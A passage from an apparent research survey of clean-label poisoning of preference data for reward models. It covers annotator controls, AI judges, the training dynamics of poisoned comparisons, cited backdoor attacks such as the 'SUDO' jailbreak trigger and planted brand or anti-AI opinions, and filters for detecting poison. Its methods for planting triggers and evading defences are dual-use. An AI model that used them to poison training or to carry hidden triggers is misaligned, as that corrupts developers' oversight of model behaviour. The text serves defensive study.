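| One worker | Majority of three |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 |
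| 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.98 | 0.999 |

Voting makes an already reliable label almost certain but makes a close call only slightly more reliable. It also helps an attacker who has planted only a few comparisons. With 50 planted comparisons and a p of 0.60, an average of 30 would favour the attacker under single labels, and about 32 under majority labels.

The formula assumes that the workers' errors are independent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, single labels matched the researchers' own 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels raised this to 77%, below the 81% the formula predicts. Some of the shortfall may come from the researchers, who agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Another cause is that comparisons differ in difficulty. If workers were 94% reliable on half the comparisons and guessed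 on the other half, single labels would still be right 72% of the time, but a majority of three would be right only 74% of the time, because taking a majority doesn't make guesses more accurate.

Shared tastes also violate the assumption. The same project asked workers to rate summaries of news articles out of 7. They gave an average of 6.23 to the article's first three sentences and 5.54 to the summaries written for the news sites. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length cut their score to 5.68, removing most of the lead. Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, because they rarely checked them. A second and third worker with the same habit would make the same choice as the first.

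An attacker can exploit a taste that annotators share, because the attack needs only a predictable label, even if it is wrong. If annotators favour longer responses, putting the planted feature in the longer one might be enough. But a reward model trained on the same annotators' earlier labels has probably learned to favour length too, so a selector looking for near-ties would skip the pair. The attacker would need a taste that the annotators share but the reward model hasn't yet learned.

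### What quality controls check

Most controls are meant to catch bad workers or unreliable labels, and a clean-label attack involves neither. Gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows, are the standard example. OpenAI's contractor used some in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and the researchers discarded data from workers who did badly on quality checks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. Such questions show whether a worker is paying attention to easy cases, but an honest worker passes them and then labels the poisoned comparison honestly too.

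Removing careless workers can help the attacker. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Suppose the same share of workers, 56%, click at random and the rest give the attacker's label 90% of the time. If the developer removes the random clickers, the attacker gets that label 90% of the time instead of 68%.

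Filtering out comparisons that labellers disagree on has a similar effect. *HelpSteer2* (2024) excluded about half of all annotations, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) dropped pairs whose average preference was close to zero. Both filters keep a poisoned comparison on which everyone picks the correct answer, but remove ambiguous comparisons from ordinary users. If the selector has already raised poison's share of the queue to 5%, and the filter removes 39% of the ordinary comparisons, the share Zhang and colleagues found to be divided in MultiPref, then poison's share rises again, to 7.9%.

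Options such as "tie" and "unsure" remove poisoned comparisons that the attacker made badly. All four failures on Mechanical Turk were of this kind. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to skip very unclear requests, and Anthropic left out comparisons for which the worker chose the weakest level of preference. How many comparisons are removed depends on the annotator. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, the share of comparisons that each annotator declared a tie ranged from 0 to 25.7%. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

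Checking the comparison itself is more likely to catch poison that was labelled honestly. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both responses as invalid, and removed any comparison that even one annotator marked this way. If each of four annotators independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a strange comparison, the chance that at least one objects is 34%. Wang and colleagues also asked annotators to explain every choice in one or two sentences. They collected these explanations for other purposes, but a developer could use them to look for features that keep appearing in preferred responses and are never mentioned in the explanations, such as a brand name in tax advice.

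Workers could also report suspicious items, but someone would have to tell them what to look for. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an attacker can change the trigger to make it hard to describe. In text, each poisoned comparison may look innocent, and workers could notice the attack only by seeing the pattern repeat. About 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's early data and could raise problems in a shared chat channel. If an attacker planted 50 comparisons in that data, a typical worker in this group would see about two. Among the 6,400 annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference, hardly anyone would see more than one.

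### Who does the labelling

As far as public evidence shows, the typical annotators for leading chatbots are no longer anonymous crowd workers. Anthropic relied mainly on Mechanical Turk in 2022, but OpenAI had already hired a screened team of about 40 contractors. For their newer dataset, Wang and colleagues used vendors who required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, software experience for code and fluency for other languages. They also noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having the strongest AI models.

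Specialist labellers make some clean-label attacks easier. A tax adviser will spot a wrong deduction that a crowd worker would miss, so the correct response wins more reliably and the feature planted in it gains more reward. But if that feature is a recommendation for a particular brand, the adviser is also more likely to question it.

Some labels attributed to humans may come from language models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of these, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those had noticed workers using language models. Earlier studies they cite put the share of workers doing so at 30–40% for writing tasks and 34% for open-ended questions. The rate could be quite different when workers choose between two responses. Language model use would also be harder to detect there, because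 a click has no writing style and the main clue would be unusual speed. Wang and colleagues banned language models but allowed web searches. If three workers paste a comparison into the same chatbot, the developer pays for three labels that reflect roughly one opinion.

### When the annotator is an AI judge

Developers can also openly use a language model as the annotator. AI judges often match the human consensus better than individual people do. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, two people agreed 56% of the time, while the AI judge matched the majority 72% of the time. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 chatbot responses. OpenAI's o3 had an agreement score of 0.58 with their average rating, while individual workers had a score of 0.32 with the average of the others.

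*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that AI judges do worse where people disagree. Five people annotated each item. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and on those the AI judge gave the same yes-or-no verdict as they did 93% of the time. The comparisons that suit a clean-label attack are ones people can decide, so an AI judge would usually label them as people would.

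Melikidze and colleagues trained their reward model on an AI judge's verdicts. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average won. The researchers chose an AI judge to make large experiments affordable and repeatable, and say they don't aim to replace human judgement fully. When a developer trains a reward model on an AI judge's verdicts, the attack works as it does with human annotators, except that the judge supplies the label.

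The system that Xu and colleagues published in October 2025 works differently. While the policy is training, it writes several responses to each prompt, and the preference model estimates the reward gap for each pair. If the preference model's uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold, a stronger language model judges the pair instead and declares a winner or a tie. The training procedure then compares each response with the others by averaging these gaps:

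advantage of a response = average of its reward gaps over the other responses to the same prompt

A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write that response again. The judge's verdict replaces the estimated gap in this formula and never enters the preference model's training data. An outsider who triggers the judge therefore can't poison the preference model this way, though the verdict still affects the policy directly. Xu and colleagues measure only model ignorance when deciding which pairs to send, because a judge can't settle a question on which people disagree.

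If a developer trains the reward model on verdicts from a public AI model, the attacker can privately run that model on thousands of candidate comparisons and submit only those that get the needed label. The attacker could not do this with a crowd of human labellers. Asking the same AI judge three times adds little protection, since it repeats its errors. Even if the judge is not public, the attacker can try to write a prompt that sways its verdict, whereas a human annotator might find such a prompt odd and skip it.

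## What selected poison does to the reward model and the policy

A poisoned comparison that enters the queue and is labeled honestly can waste money that would have paid for a useful label, make the reward model less accurate in general, or plant a trigger that makes the policy misbehave on prompts the attacker chooses. Wasting money is easiest because it works with any label. Planting a trigger is harder, and in nearly all the experiments where this succeeded, the attacker controlled the labels.

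### A wasted labelling budget

Suppose a share w of the queue teaches the reward model nothing, for example because the two responses say the same thing in different words. A budget of N labels then buys only

useful labels = (1 − w)N

If a share w of the labeling queue is poison, the developer has to pay for N / (1 − w) labels to get N useful ones. That would be 1.8 times as many labels if poison filled 45% of the queue, as in the first batch of Zhi and colleagues' image experiment, and 1.05 times as many at 4.5%, their figure for the full budget. At five minutes per comparison, a 45% share of 10,000 labels would waste 375 hours of work.

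An attacker who makes the developer waste enough labels removes the reason for using active learning. Melo and colleagues' selector needed 33% fewer labels than random selection, so the saving would disappear if uninformative poison filled a third of its queue. If the developer labels 1% of the pool and the selector picks every poisoned item, the attacker needs to poison only 0.33% of the pool.

These figures are calculations, since nobody has measured this kind of waste with preference comparisons. They are also upper estimates, because ordinary users submit many questions that produce near-identical responses, and a poisoned tie that replaces an ordinary tie adds no waste.

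### The weight of one comparison

To steer the reward model, the attacker needs labels that push it in a consistent direction. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each label pushes with a weight equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite result:

weight = 1 − sigmoid(winner's score − loser's score)

The weight is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and about 0.018 at a gap of 4. Other things being equal, a near-tie therefore initially moves the model about 28 times as much as a result the model already predicted with a gap of 4.

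The weight shrinks as the model learns. Suppose the two responses in each of the attacker's comparisons differ only in one planted feature, whose reward starts at zero, and the developer trains on these comparisons in small steps. Each step's size is the weight times the developer's learning rate. When the feature's reward has reached v, the learning rates of all the steps so far add up to v + e^v − 1. This sum is 2.7 for a reward of 1 and 57.6 for a reward of 4, so poison needs 21 times as much training to create the stronger preference.

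Whether near-ties start with more weight also depends on how the developer trains. If the developer retrains from a pretrained model after every batch, all comparisons start with reward gaps close to zero, and so with nearly equal weight. Ordinary comparisons lose weight as the model learns to predict their labels from one another, while poisoned ones keep theirs until the model finds something that predicts their labels, which may be the planted feature. In DPO, the starting weights are exactly equal. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) points out that the policy and its reference are the same model at the start of training, so every implicit reward gap is zero.

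An attacker who flips labels gains nothing by choosing comparisons the model is uncertain about, because a flip changes the training signal as much on a confident prediction as on a near-tie. If the model gives response A a probability p of winning, a vote for B pushes the model toward B with strength p, and a vote for A pushes it toward A with strength 1 − p. Switching the vote from B to A changes the push by the sum of the two, which is always 1. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves this for DPO with a simplified class of policies and gives a similar result for reward models that are weighted sums of features. Experiments with flipped labels therefore provide little evidence about whether uncertainty-based selection helps an attacker.

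### General loss of accuracy

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much flipped labels reduce a reward model's accuracy. They trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets after flipping up to 5% of the labels. They chose the pairs to flip at random, by the reward gap, or by safety-related features inside the reward model. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into simpler parts that people can often interpret. The table shows benchmark scores for the 1-billion-parameter model.

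| Pairs with flipped labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5%, chosen by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Random errors barely changed the safety score, while well-chosen errors cut it by 20 points. But the attacker got this result by reversing the labels that gave the clearest training signal about safety. An outsider who submits the same pairs to honest annotators gets correct labels and makes the reward model safer.

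A clean-label attacker would struggle to reduce overall accuracy, because each honest label is a correct example of what people prefer. The reward model could still learn a misleading pattern from these labels, but this would mostly reduce accuracy on comparisons where that pattern appears. Accuracy did collapse with correct labels in Müller and Böttinger's image and audio experiments, though much of that may have come from using the budget on useless items.

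### Triggers planted with chosen labels

Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) used preference data to plant a trigger word, "SUDO". The attacker added the word to prompts and tampered with the feedback, so that the trained policy complied with harmful requests containing it. Other attacks soon followed with different targets, such as favourable mentions of an entity in *Best-of-Venom*. In *RankPoison* (2024), a malicious annotator flipped labels to make the policy write longer responses.

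*PoisonBench* (2024) tested poisoned preference data on a wide range of models. One type of attack inserted specific content, such as a brand name, into responses, and the other made the model less helpful or more toxic when a trigger appeared. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) report in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* that the effects in these tests followed a log-linear relationship with the share of data poisoned, and that models often responded to variations of the trigger that were not in the training data.

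In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a trigger that doesn't depend on exact words. Their attacker is a corrupt annotator who adds angry sentences to requests for help with violence and flips the labels to favour harmful responses. After training, other angry sentences also set off the backdoor.

Wu and colleagues, who developed the BenchDoor attacks on benchmarks, also tried poisoning through DPO. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response expressed a negative view of AI that the user hadn't asked for, and the rejected one gave similar information without that view.

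| Study | What the attacker controls | Poisoned share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr's trigger, repeated by Dutta and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B | Prompts and labels | 1% and 10% | Harmful responses to 71% and 87% of triggered requests |
| *RankPoison* | Labels | 1–5% | Longer responses |
| *Best-of-Venom* | Prompts, responses and labels | 1–5% | Changed sentiment towards a chosen entity |
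| *PoisonBench* | Preference data, including labels | Varied | Log-linear effect |
| Dutta and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Prompts and labels | 1% and 10% | Harmful responses to 72% and 86% of requests with unseen angry sentences |
| Shi and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Labels | 5% | Safety score down from 92.3 to 71.8 |
| Wu and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | Prompts, responses and labels | 10% | Negative views of AI in 30% of responses, up from 1% |
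| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Prompts, responses and labels | 10% | Negative views of AI in 7% of responses, up from 1% |

The 1–5% range for the early attacks comes from a summary by Dutta and colleagues. Their own success rates should be compared with the rates of harmful responses to ordinary inputs, which were 24% and 28% for the poisoned Llama models.

None of these results shows that a clean-label attack would work. An honest annotator comparing a refusal with instructions for violence would usually choose the refusal, so the reward model would learn to reward refusals when the trigger is present. Wu and colleagues' pairs are closer to what an honest annotator might accept, but the two responses in each pair carry similar information, so annotators would have little reason to prefer the one with the unrequested opinion. Of the text attacks described so far, only Chen and colleagues'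 limited the attacker to prompts, and it poisoned the policy's training after the reward model was finished.

### Clean labels on altered images

The nearest exceptions involve images. When Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the comparisons with their clean-label attack, one reward model chose bloody pictures of traffic accidents 98% of the time, up from 26%, and pictures of fruit with strawberries every time, up from 56%. When they used this method against Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, strawberries appeared in 90% of its fruit pictures after training with a reward model and 97% after DPO, up from 6%.

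Duan and colleagues appear to have given every poisoned pair the intended label during training. Their blind test suggests that people would have chosen that label 92% of the time, so human labels would have slightly weakened the poison's effect without changing its direction.

Jian and Yang attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Suppose the attacker wants a model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Each poisoned comparison shows a photograph of Biden, asks who it is and prefers the answer "Biden" to "Trump". The label is correct, but the attacker has changed the photograph's pixels slightly. To find the changes, Jian and Yang maximise

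cosine similarity(g_target, g_poison)

where g_poison is the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned pairs, and g_target is the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer on photographs of Trump. When these gradients point the same way, a training step that fits the poisoned pairs also weakens the correct answer for Trump.

The table compares this method with four others on Qwen3-VL-2B. It shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer on new, unaltered pictures.

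| Training data | Labels correct | Trump called Biden, 2% poison | Red car called blue, 5% poison | Red light called green, 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alterations | Yes | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random pixel changes | Yes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | Yes | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Gradient matching | Yes | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Flipped labels | No | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

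Correct labels therefore provided almost no protection in this test. Feature collision did badly, although Duan and colleagues' attack relies on it. Jian and Yang suggest that it works less well here because the meanings of responses are finer-grained than class labels. Duan and colleagues' reward models were also easier targets, since they took a frozen encoder's features as input and produced a single score.

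Like Duan and colleagues' attack, this one needs the parameters of a public model and involves no selector. Both attacks hide the planted signal in pixels, which a text attacker can't do. No one has yet shown that honest labels on poisoned text comparisons can plant a trigger in a reward model.

### From the reward model to the policy

How much a biased reward model changes the policy depends on how often the policy already shows the planted feature. If training fully maximised reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model, each response's probability would be proportional to

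probability under the reference model × e^(reward / τ)

where τ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the feature appears in a share b of the reference model's responses, has no other connection with reward, and earns an extra reward of Δ because of the poison. Its share after training is then

b·e^(Δ/τ) / (1 − b + b·e^(Δ/τ))

If the reference model names a brand in 2% of its tax advice and the poison adds 1 to the reward for naming it, the share rises to 13% when τ is 0.5 and to almost 100% when τ is 0.1. A small bias in the reward model can therefore have a large effect on the policy if the penalty is weak. If the reference model names the brand in only one response in a million, the formula gives a share of 2.2% even when τ is 0.1.

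Actual training may not reach even that, because it can only reinforce responses the policy writes. A policy that samples 100,000 responses during training would probably never produce a one-in-a-million feature. Duan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style. The poisoned reward model scored such pictures higher, but the original generator produced none in 256 attempts. Training with the reward model raised the rate to only 2%, while DPO, which trains directly on the supplied images, raised it to 16%.

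The reward model also seems to weaken the attack in general. In eight of Duan and colleagues' 12 combinations of generator and target, the planted concept appeared more often after DPO than after training with a reward model. Dutta and colleagues found a similar, modest difference for text. With 1% poison, Gemma-2B gave harmful responses to 62% of requests with unseen triggers after DPO and 57% after training with a reward model, and with 10% poison it did so for 76% and 69%.

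Even when training acts directly on the policy, a learned preference may not appear in what the model writes. After DPO, Wu and colleagues' Pythia model assigned a higher probability to the poisoned response than to the alternative in 98.7% of the training pairs, up from 6.5%. Their Qwen model did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. Yet the planted opinion appeared in only 30% of Pythia's responses to new prompts and 7% of Qwen's.

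Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because DPO trains only the relative probability of two responses. Suppose a model initially gives the poisoned response a probability of one in a trillion and the alternative one in a billion. Training can reverse that preference by cutting the alternative to one in a quadrillion, without making the model any more likely to write the poisoned response. Alternatively, the models may have memorised the training pairs without learning a general rule. The test didn't measure preferences between responses to new prompts, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

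Dutta and colleagues may have seen strong results, compared with Wu and colleagues' modest ones, because they also used poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example responses. Wu and colleagues started from clean fine-tuned models and introduced poison only through DPO. An outsider who affects only the reward model's comparisons is closer to Wu and colleagues' setup and has even less influence over the text the policy trains on.

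### Share or number of poisoned items

Preference-poisoning results are usually reported as percentages, but the number of poisoned items may matter more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

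That experiment was on pretraining, where a model learns to predict text before any preference training. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning but didn't test preference data. In both settings, the attacker also wrote the output the model learned to produce. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) needed about 200 poisoned examples regardless of dataset size, but they used a form of training where a program checks answers and there is no reward model.

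Theory for preference data seems to point the other way. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites an earlier proof that an attacker who adds comparisons to mislead the training needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. It also proves that an attacker who flips labels to reach a target policy exactly needs at least

‖g‖ / (2τ) flips

where g is the gradient of the clean training loss at the target policy. This loss is a sum over all comparisons, so g generally grows with the dataset if the clean comparisons contradict the target.

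A simple calculation suggests how both results could be right. Suppose k poisoned comparisons all favour a planted feature. In another m clean comparisons, one response has the feature and the labels split evenly. If the responses are otherwise equally good, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels predicts that the response with the feature wins with probability

(k + m/2) / (k + m)

With 50 poisoned comparisons and 10 clean ones, this is 92%. With 1,000 clean ones it is 52%, and the attacker would need 5,000 poisoned comparisons to get back to 92%. The clean comparisons in the formula are only those that involve the same feature in the same context, not the whole dataset. For a brand name in answers about an obscure tax form, that number may stay near zero however much data the developer collects, so a fixed number of poisoned comparisons could be enough. For a common feature such as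 length, that number grows with the dataset, so the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data.

If a fixed number of poisoned comparisons is enough, uncertainty-based selection helps the attacker mainly by reducing how much they have to submit. But concentrating the poison could also weaken it. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when these were packed densely into training batches, probably because fewer training steps then contained any. This would matter if the developer updated the reward model on only the newest labels. Mixing old and new comparisons before training would spread the poison out and, going by that result, make each poisoned comparison more effective.

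### Finding poison after labelling

Developers can check labelled data before training on it, but most checks look for wrong labels. An attacker who flips labels has reason to flip as few as possible, and *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows how to produce the same reward function with fewer flips than existing attacks use. *SAGE* (2026) notes that clean-label poison, which is correctly labelled, passes inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

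Shi and colleagues used the safety features from their sparse autoencoder to rank comparisons by how well the preferred response matched known signs of safety, then discarded the worst matches. Removing 4% of the original dataset raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. This method finds labels that contradict a standard the developer already has, and a correct tax answer that names a brand need not contradict any such standard. However, the developer could also use the autoencoder to list unexpected features that separate preferred responses from rejected ones.

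Other filters look for unusual text. In the supervised fine-tuning data that Wu and colleagues poisoned, a filter for improbable wording caught at most 2.8% of the poisoned examples when set to flag 5% of clean ones, because the poisoned examples typically had more predictable wording.

Paraphrasing prompts before training removes some triggers. When Wu and colleagues had language models reword poisoned benchmark questions, the rewording removed all of the rare tokens and almost all of the invisible characters. A trigger based on the topic of AI survived in more than 99% of the questions, because rewording a question doesn't change its topic. A trigger based on tax questions would survive for the same reason.

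Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences against their angry triggers, including filters for the training data, changes to the trained model and checks on its output. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 76% of requests with unseen triggers. Five defences left the success rate at 70% or more, and the sixth, which merges the poisoned model with others, reduced it to 53%. The team also asked GPT-5.2 to look for poisoned examples. It did better the more they told it about the trigger, but a developer wouldn't normally have that information.

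Filtering the finished model's output works if the planted behaviour is something the developer already bans. In Duan and colleagues' tests, 62% of generated accident pictures showed blood. With an image filter, only 4% both showed blood and passed, though the filter rejected 75% of all the pictures. The filter had almost no effect when the planted feature was strawberries, and a filter for harmful text would likewise let a brand recommendation through.

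Active learning gives the developer another way to look for poison. If part of the queue is chosen at random, the developer can count how often each phrase appears in the preferred response but not in the rejected one, and compare the counts for the random part with those for the part chosen by uncertainty. A phrase planted by an attacker who exploits the selector should be much more common in the uncertain part. Nobody has tested this on preference data, and it would raise false alarms, because uncertain comparisons also differ from random ones in subject and difficulty. The developer would have to read the flagged comparisons and judge whether the phrase had anything to do with why people preferred the response.
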